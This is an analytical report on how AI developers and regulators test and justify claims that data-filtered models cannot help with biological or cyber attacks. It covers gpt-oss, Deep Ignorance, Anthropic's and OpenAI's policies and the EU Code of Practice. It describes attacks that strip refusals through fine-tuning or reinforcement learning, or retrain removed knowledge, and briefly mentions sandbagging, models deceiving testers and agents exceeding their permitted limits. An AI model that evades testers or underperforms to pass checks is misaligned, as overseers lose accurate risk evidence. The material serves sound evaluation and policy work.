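"We did not observe the capability" is the weakest wording. It could describe a model that testers questioned once or attacked for months, so supporting it takes only a record of the tests, the model version and the number of attempts. Meta made this kind of claim when it said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from its Llama 3.1 model. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the statement referred to the model with or without its safeguards.

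"We could not elicit the capability within this budget" is stronger because it describes a search. To support it, the developer has to report the attacks, the resources each used, how each was tuned, the best score and the positive-control results. The budget doesn't have to match a real adversary's, so the statement doesn't establish what a real adversary could do.

"The model is unable to do this" is a prediction that other people will fail to make it do so. The claim needs to name an adversary and an end date. It also needs all the evidence required for the budget claim, plus a budget at least as large as the adversary's, a danger level chosen in advance, a sufficient margin and an attack by an outside team.

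The abstract of Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al.) contains claims of all three strengths. Deep Ignorance reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", which covers only what was observed, and resistance to fine-tuning on "up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens", which states a budget. It also says that the filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge", which goes further than the evidence, because the tests measured proxy knowledge and the filtered models still beat chance on multiple-choice questions. A safer claim would have been that the models scored near chance when the test presented each answer separately.

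### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a developer that keeps its weights closed but offers fine-tuning announces:

> Because we filtered its training data, Model X cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

With the figures from the worked example and some invented details, the developer could instead write:

> In October 2026 we tested the released version of Model X on 400 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Before testing, we registered a danger level of 60 percent, the average score of trained technicians. Prompting and 48 fine-tuning runs, which cost about $20,000 in computing, raised the model's score from 31 to 42 percent. An outside team's attack did no better. The same prompting and fine-tuning raised an unfiltered twin to 66 percent and recovered 33 of the 34 points we had hidden in a control model. Allowing 5 points for error and 10 for a year of progress brings Model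 X's total to 57. We conclude that, until October 2027, three people with undergraduate biology training and $20,000 cannot raise the model's score to 60 percent by prompting or fine-tuning. We do not claim this for people who also give the model relevant papers, because with papers it scored 47 percent, or 62 with the same allowances. We did not test attacks in languages other than English.

The new version no longer mentions biological weapons, because linking a troubleshooting score to weapons takes a separate argument. It also reveals a serious weakness that the original announcement hid. Anyone can find published papers, so a reader might reasonably decide that the claim offers little protection.

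### Keeping details from attackers

A full report could help the people the data filtering is meant to guard against. Even a list of failed attacks can save an attacker time, and the settings for the most successful one provide a starting point. A filter's keyword list could help someone assemble the missing training data.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading AI developers, divides evaluation information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public gets the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also get the detailed threat models and elicitation methods. Specific vulnerabilities and details of the training data stay private, although a developer may say publicly that it excluded a subject such as virology.

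Many of the experts behind these tiers wanted elicitation methods to be public, but they did not reach a consensus. One compromise was to publish the hours spent and the general approach. Some also argued for more openness about inability claims, partly because details are less dangerous if the model lacks the capability. This holds only if the claim is true, and outsiders need the details to check that. Relying on this reasoning is especially risky for an open-weight model, because an attack that narrowly failed might succeed with better data.

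But most of the checklist would be little help to an attacker. Developers can usually publish the danger level, the margin, the filter's error rates, the number of runs and the positive-control results. They have a stronger case for withholding datasets, exact prompts and the best training settings. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models, including the unfiltered twin. That was reasonable for a small research model, but releasing a twin with dangerous capabilities would be reckless.

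Developers can give the sensitive details to a regulator or outside reviewer and publish a summary. Under STREAM, they lose no marks for leaving the details out of the public report if it includes a statement from the independent body that received them. Bowen and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes write the public summaries, so that developers don't control the wording. At a minimum, they want developers to say publicly whether a model crossed each danger threshold. That isn't enough to support an inability claim, since a score "below 60" could be 20 or 59. Publishing a rounded score would give readers a much better idea of how far the model fell below the threshold, with very little benefit to attackers.

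*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testers, recommends that evaluators who keep their test questions secret describe how they created and checked the dataset, and possibly give synthetic examples. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Outside reviewers should disclose theirs too, and should say whether they only read the developer's report, reran the developer's attacks or designed their own.

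## How developers treat the gap between default and elicited performance

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the larger model scored about 0 percent because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20 percent. Before the release, OpenAI had trained a copy of the model not to refuse, trained it further on biology and given it a web browser. That copy scored higher than the experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data, so this is one of the few public attacks on a filtered commercial model.

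### What OpenAI filtered and how it attacked

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, using filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. After pretraining, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They also assumed that this adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the adversary, they used OpenAI's system for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward.

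Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions. For the biology attack, they trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. The training data included public benchmarks (among them the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP), OpenAI's internal datasets, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. Wallace and colleagues think a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data.

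This was a strong attack because it removed the refusals and gave the model access to documents. But the team did not try further pretraining on the documents that the CBRN filter had removed, and they acknowledge that this might have raised the scores. Such training is the most obvious attack on a filtered model, and OpenAI presumably still had the documents. A run over 300 million tokens, about the length of the Deep Ignorance attack, would cost only about $700 at $4 per H100-hour, even if the model used all of its roughly 120 billion weights for every token.

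### The biology results

The main comparison was with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

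| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

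For the last test, which was new, biologists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory and nobody could find online, then wrote three troubleshooting questions about each. The fine-tuned model did worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically to improve that skill.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

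The team also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer counts. This didn't improve the model's score on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, but repeated attempts could still help in other ways. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. More votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win, but an attacker who could recognise the right answer would have an 83 percent chance of seeing it within five tries. Wallace and colleagues list methods that might still raise performance, including having another model choose the best of several answers.

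### The cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, malicious fine-tuning made little difference. After the team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, or choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

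Wallace and colleagues explain that the biology attack worked better because most of its gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser, whereas the original model never refused the hacking exercises and browsing rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed those exercises because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon.

Better software around the model might correct some of those faults, and Wallace and colleagues say their own software was basic. A small elicitation gap at release could therefore widen later, especially now that stronger models can write scaffolds for weaker ones. Models have also improved since the study. In August 2025 the team described every model it had evaluated as meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, but a year later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary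 evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the level above High.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology because OpenAI had not filtered its biology data in the same way. But after they removed o4-mini's refusals using the same training data as for gpt-oss, the two models had similar biology scores.

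The team concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains in safety. They also saw a possible advantage in that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

Both conclusions are more convincing for the datasets that OpenAI halved than for the documents it removed. If a fact appears in 200 documents, a model trained on 100 of them has probably still learned it, and the other 100 would add little. This reasoning does not apply to a fact that appeared only in the removed documents. The comparison may not have tested the removal at all, because the only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues describe is the downsampling. If OpenAI also used the CBRN filters on o4-mini's data, both models would have missed the same documents.

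o4-mini is also a poor substitute for an unfiltered twin. Two models with the same general scores can differ in biology for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as size or later training. A proper comparison at small scale would have been affordable. At the same prices as before, training a filtered and an unfiltered model of the Deep Ignorance size would cost about $150,000 in computing, far less than the budget of OpenAI's assumed attacker.

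Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, found OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with his own team's and with Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he called for more public and transparent research on pretraining. The results don't necessarily conflict. His team removed every document its filter caught, while OpenAI kept about half the text in the datasets it reduced. His team's tests also mostly measured recall of facts, while several of OpenAI's measured troubleshooting, which may depend more on general biology and reasoning.

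### Inability and added risk

Wallace and colleagues left the final judgement of gpt-oss's risk to OpenAI's wider review, but their results suggest an inability argument. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, and o3 was below High, so gpt-oss was probably below High too.

The weakness of this argument is its uncertain safety margin. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by a point on one test and roughly matched it on SecureBio's, so gpt-oss could be safely below High only if o3 was. How far below High o3 was is unclear, and OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Some of the test scores were uncertain by several points, and nobody can withdraw gpt-oss if a better attack appears. The study is good evidence that OpenAI's methods could not take the model much beyond o3 in August 2025, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with $1 million could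 not take it past High in 2027.

The evidence about added risk is stronger. Other open models already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The comparison with the fine-tuned version probably overstated the added risk, because the team hadn't fine-tuned the other open models for biology. Even so, gpt-oss was significantly better at troubleshooting, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might slightly increase biological risk.

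Low added risk doesn't establish inability, because the existing models could be dangerous too. Small additions also accumulate. If each of ten releases scores 4 points higher than the last, the final model is 40 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this accumulation and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Neither argument depends on the filter. OpenAI compared the attacked model's scores with those of other models, and its only test of filtering found almost no effect. The gpt-oss release is therefore a useful example of how to attack an open model, but it provides very little evidence that filtering makes a capable model unable to help.

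### The dispute over filtering at Anthropic

Anthropic also investigated filtering material about chemical and biological weapons out of training data, and decided against relying on it. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, explained on X that removing only material directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. He expected this to become a bigger problem as models increasingly do their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering to address this too, but the result did not give enough assurance against misuse.

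Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve them, but that this would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic chose instead to rely on classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei still saw the appeal of filtering, since a model that really lacked the knowledge would be safe even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

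A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, speaking personally, welcomed the statement but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions from it. The co-author asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether it had used a keyword list or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. The last question mattered because *Deep Ignorance* had found that adding more general biology in place of the removed text prevented most of the loss of useful knowledge.

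Those are the right questions, because Wei's statement included no scores, model sizes or error rates. The statement is still consistent with Anthropic's published experiment, in which about two thirds of the model's above-chance performance remained after filtering.

The two sides were also largely defending different claims. Wei's concern about tools bears on the documents claim, which was already false for the Deep Ignorance models. The co-author's results support the knowledge claim, and to some extent the cost claim, for small open models. Filtering adds less when a company with a closed model screens conversations for dangerous research. The developer of an open model can't do this after release, so even a filter that only raises the cost of an attack may be worth having.

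The co-author suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A company could filter the data for the model that most people use, then train a second version on the removed material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Evaluators could also use the second version in place of the unfiltered twin.

### How Anthropic's rules have changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, once required evaluators to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold scaling buffer below each danger threshold, as set out in the 2023 version. If scores rise by 6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, as in the earlier example, that buffer is worth only about 5 points, while the strongest techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have been worth about 8.

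Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The company had also struggled to follow its own rules. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

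Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a demanding standard but gave no numbers. It required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people build CBRN weapons.

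Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Enough to represent realistic attackers, on models without safety training, with at least basic fine-tuning | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no stated minimum |
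| Assumed attacker | People with undergraduate-level technical training; at a higher threshold, moderately resourced state programmes | People with undergraduate-level technical training; for novel weapons, teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Margin | Room for widely accessible improvements, plus informal forecasts up to the next full test | No stated margin |
| If Anthropic cannot rule a capability out | It acts as though the model has the capability | It explains in a regular Risk Report whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold and whether the benefits justify the risk |

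GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.4 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card (the safety document published with a model), describes a shift from ruling thresholds in or out to assessing overall risk.

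The rewrite weakens the burden of proof for inability claims. An inconclusive test used to count against the developer automatically, but Anthropic now weighs it together with everything else. The new version improves on the old one in other respects. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument about added risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

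Anthropic still responds cautiously to uncertainty about known weapons. Version 3.4 commits it to keeping at least the protections it activated for Opus 4. A news item on Webull, an online trading platform, reported that the company was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help sophisticated users with dangerous biology. The Western Journal quoted the company as adding that, for newer models, "we cannot make that same assurance".

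Anthropic still makes inability claims about novel weapons. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to design one. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold. But the reviewers thought the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, and that poor elicitation might have affected one of the automated tests. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that its elicitation was good enough.

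### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate document on complying with new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans to run cheap "Scalable Evaluations" often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. This is sensible on a limited budget if the cheap tests reliably show when a deep dive is needed. They may not for a filtered model, because the model will score low on a cheap test with plain prompts whether the knowledge is missing or only hard to elicit.

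OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound, but a reader can't work out from this how large the margin should be. A model that scores 42 might be capable of 45, which is well below a danger level of 60, or of 65, which is above it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging as a research category, a risk that it doesn't yet track as closely as biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity as a reason for strengthening its monitoring and containment work during training.

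### What companies report about their tests

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' public reports with the elicitation requirements in the EU's code of practice. Only three companies had described any elicitation.

| Company and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several attempts per question, longer reasoning, tools, prompts revised after failures, versions without refusals |
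| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking exercises, repeated trials of AI research tasks, tools, scaffolding, versions without refusals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, 50 in tests of deceptive behaviour, tools, scaffolding, revised prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

Google DeepMind's attempt counts are useful because readers can use them to calculate how high a model's success rate could be even if every attempt failed. If a model fails all 50 attempts at an exercise, and the attempts are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 5.8 percent per attempt. An adversary with 20 attempts could still have up to a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If all of OpenAI's 12 attempts failed, the upper bound would be 22 percent per attempt.

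The Future of Life Institute also noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 didn't specify which technique the company had used in each evaluation. The only fine-tuning the comparison records for any company is post-training such as removing refusals. OpenAI had gone much further with gpt-oss, which the comparison didn't cover, by training the model to be good at the dangerous tasks.

Three of the five companies with no reported elicitation had released their models' weights: Meta (Llama 4), DeepSeek (R1) and Z.ai (GLM-4.6). Default scores are especially misleading for open models. Developers of closed models were still testing without refusals in 2026. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of automated influence campaigns that included a version of the model without refusals.

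Companies disclose even less about filtering. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's filter in two sentences and don't give its error rates or the share of documents it removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies could easily afford research like *Deep Ignorance* but "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Those motives may explain why a company would withhold its datasets, but they are a weak reason to withhold a filter's precision and recall, which would reveal little about the data.

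## How government testers and regulators treat the gap

Anthropic withdrew its numerical rules for elicitation in 2024, and neither the EU nor the British and American government testers have published a minimum of their own. The British institute has a method for running elicitation experiments. The American centre published scores with notes on how it obtained them, at least until the summer of 2026. The EU has a written demand for strong elicitation, and since August 2026 it can enforce the law behind that demand.

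### The UK protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation work because methods varied between teams and often failed to carry over to new models and tasks. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises its checklist, which covers the work from design to reporting:

1. Before the main experiment, testers choose a baseline to measure gains against, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study.
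2. They keep the tasks for developing a technique separate from the tasks for measuring it, and consider whether the two sets differ in ways that would distort the result.
3. They find and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as having the model reason step by step.
4. They write up the results in a common format, including the techniques that didn't work.

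The second step separates real gains from overfitting, which here means picking a prompt that suits the test questions only by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government testers from ten jurisdictions, including the UK, the US and the EU, suggests using 2 to 5 items for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is over. The network also recommends that testers agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model.

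Those percentages would be a poor choice for an inability claim. On the 400-question test in the earlier example, they would leave about 100 questions for the final set. The allowance for sampling error would rise from 4 points to 8 and the total from 57 to 61, above the danger level of 60, so a model that had passed would fail. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator could tune on 100 questions and keep 300 for the final score, which would cut the allowance to about 5 points and the total to 58.

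Overfitting makes a model look more capable than it is, so the split mainly protects the developer from a false alarm. For an inability claim, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error. The network advises testers to check for this by reading transcripts of failed runs, which may show misread instructions, formatting errors or subtle refusals. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse without any visible fault.

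The institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. But its summary of techniques lists prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds and groups of models that criticise each other, and omits fine-tuning. A tester who used only the listed techniques on a filtered model could supply documents through a search tool but would not try to train the missing subject back in. The institute knows fine-tuning well, since it took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

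### What the institute says about its own tests

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, does include fine-tuning. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most a well-motivated actor could get from a model. It thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

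The institute described three tiers of testing, which it was still piloting:

| Tier | Methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests, with low confidence that they reach the model's best performance | A few days |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly trials with human participants | Several weeks |

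Worrying or surprising results in one tier trigger the next. This saves effort with most models, but for filtered ones it has the same weakness as OpenAI's less intensive tests, because a low score on the light tier would not lead to further testing, whatever the reason for the score. The institute listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question. If a model's release depends on an inability claim, that claim should be enough to trigger the higher tiers, regardless of the model's first scores.

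The same document lists reasons to test a model again, including the launch of a fine-tuning service, new tools such as web search, and outsiders discovering better ways to elicit capabilities. Any of these could invalidate an inability claim about a filtered model without any change to its weights.

### What the American scores measure

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated two open-weight Chinese models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much elicitation went into the scores.

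CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It used a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI measured the capabilities of the closed American models with their external safeguards, such as classifiers, turned off. But it left refusal training in place on every model and did not test any version with that training removed.

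These scores therefore measure what a well-configured model does for a competent user, rather than its default performance or the best an attacker could get. Some may underestimate even that. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and limits on the length of the model's work.

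Leaving the refusal training on probably mattered little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten tasks that required building software exploits. It refused some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than the American models did. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, and anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals.

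CAISI's biology safeguard test would be hard to interpret for a filtered model, because it measures whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A filtered model without refusal training might write long, detailed and wrong answers, and look more dangerous than an unfiltered model that refuses. *DualChem*, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, measures accuracy by contrast. Scale ran about 30 models on its 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The test could at least detect a filter that had removed the relevant chemistry, since that should lower the score.

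American guidance is voluntary and still in draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, and the international network based its own advice on that draft. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a second draft guide for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the help a model adds to what a person could already do. Guidance on measuring uplift would be most useful for the documents claim.

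The centre's future role is uncertain. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* (2026), an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, reported that the centre had no permanent head and that Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it includes any elicitation beyond prompting.

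### What the EU Code demands

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all of which have released open-weight models, are not on the list. They can still comply with the Act by other means, but they haven't committed to the Code's rules on elicitation.

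Those rules are in Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. They must also give the model tools and software equivalent to those it is likely to have in normal use.

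The requirement that evaluators match the attacker also sets the minimum budget for an inability claim, though Barnett and Thiergart would require evaluators to be better than the attackers. Under the Code, the developer's own risk scenarios determine which attackers evaluators must match, so a developer that considers only novices with a chat window has to match only that group.

The appendix leaves unclear whether a developer must fine-tune a filtered model on the removed subject. It lists fine-tuning as one example of an elicitation method, along with prompts, scaffolding, tools and test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering). The Future of Life Institute also interprets the list as a set of examples in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer could also argue that elicitation means bringing out what a model can already do, and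 that training it on virology papers gives it a new ability.

Other parts of the chapter weaken that argument. Data filtering is the first example in its list of safety mitigations, which must withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough testing of a mitigation the more the developer's judgement of acceptable risk depends on it. A developer that releases a model's weights because of its filter should therefore have to test the filter with fine-tuning attacks, the most obvious of which is training the model on the data the filter removed.

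The Code still leaves a lot to the developer. It sets no number of training steps, budget or standard for the attacker's data, and it doesn't require an unfiltered twin or a positive control. Its example of filtering covers data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as giving misleading accounts of its own reasoning, rather than data that contains dangerous knowledge. A short fine-tuning run on harmless text is arguably a fine-tuning attack. But the techniques must be state of the art, and a reviewer could cite the published 10,000-step attack to show that a short run falls below that standard.

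The Code also gives no figure for the safety margin. Signatories must set an "appropriate" margin and justify it. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, later improvements and the failure of safeguards, which are close to the allowances in the worked example. Signatories must also report how they elicited the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

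The chapter covers few models, and its chairs assumed when writing it that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class the chapter covers if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This presumption doesn't apply to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered models with the best public evidence, because by the usual formula each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 440 times less.

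### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These summaries describe the data a developer used, so they may not show what a filter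 removed or missed.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Withdrawal would work only for a closed model.

Recent enforcement has focused on safety incidents instead. The September report linked the requests to AI agents that had acted outside their permitted limits, and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these steps establishes how much elicitation Appendix 3.2 requires, or whether it includes retraining a filtered model.

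### How access limits the conclusion

Even skilled testers can't support a claim about attacks that their access doesn't let them try. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three types. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words. White-box access lets testers examine all of the model's internals and fine-tune it.

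For inability claims about filtered models, it helps to consider fine-tuning, access to the weights, and the training data separately. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can fine-tune a model without having its weights.

| What the tester has | What it can try on a filtered model | Strongest claim that a failed attack can support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Jailbreaks, worked examples, pasted documents | People limited to the same interface can't get the help |
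| Prompts and a fine-tuning service | Also harmless and adversarial fine-tuning, within the service's limits | Customers of the service can't restore the capability at a stated cost |
| Full weights | Also attacks on activations, rescaling and unrestricted training | People who download or steal the weights can't restore it at a stated cost |
| Full weights, training data and filter records | Also a check of the filter's recall, and training on the removed documents | The model lacks the knowledge, and attackers with equally good data can't restore it at a stated cost |

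Each claim also needs a sufficient budget and margin. A tester who can only prompt the model should ask for a version without refusal training, because otherwise a low score may only reflect refusals. Developers can provide this version without revealing the weights.

A tester with the weights but not the data can test a model on published virology. But if the model does badly, the tester can't tell whether the filter worked or the relevant documents were never in the data. Charnock and colleagues argue that information about training data and safeguards helps evaluators find blind spots and check a company's claims. Under the Code, evaluation teams should receive "relevant training data" as appropriate, but the text doesn't mention the documents a developer removed, which are more useful for evaluating a filtered model.

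Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the Code's standards. They consider black-box access with minimal information current best practice, suitable for minor updates or low-risk models. They suggest white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation results. A developer that releases a model because testers couldn't make it dangerous is relying on those results, so by their standard, testing the model only through prompts would not be enough.

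Testers also have limited time. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The earlier attack on a 70-billion-weight model took about 104 chip-hours, so running 30 versions of it would take about eight days on 16 chips. A tester could rent more chips, but collecting the training data also takes time and is harder to speed up.

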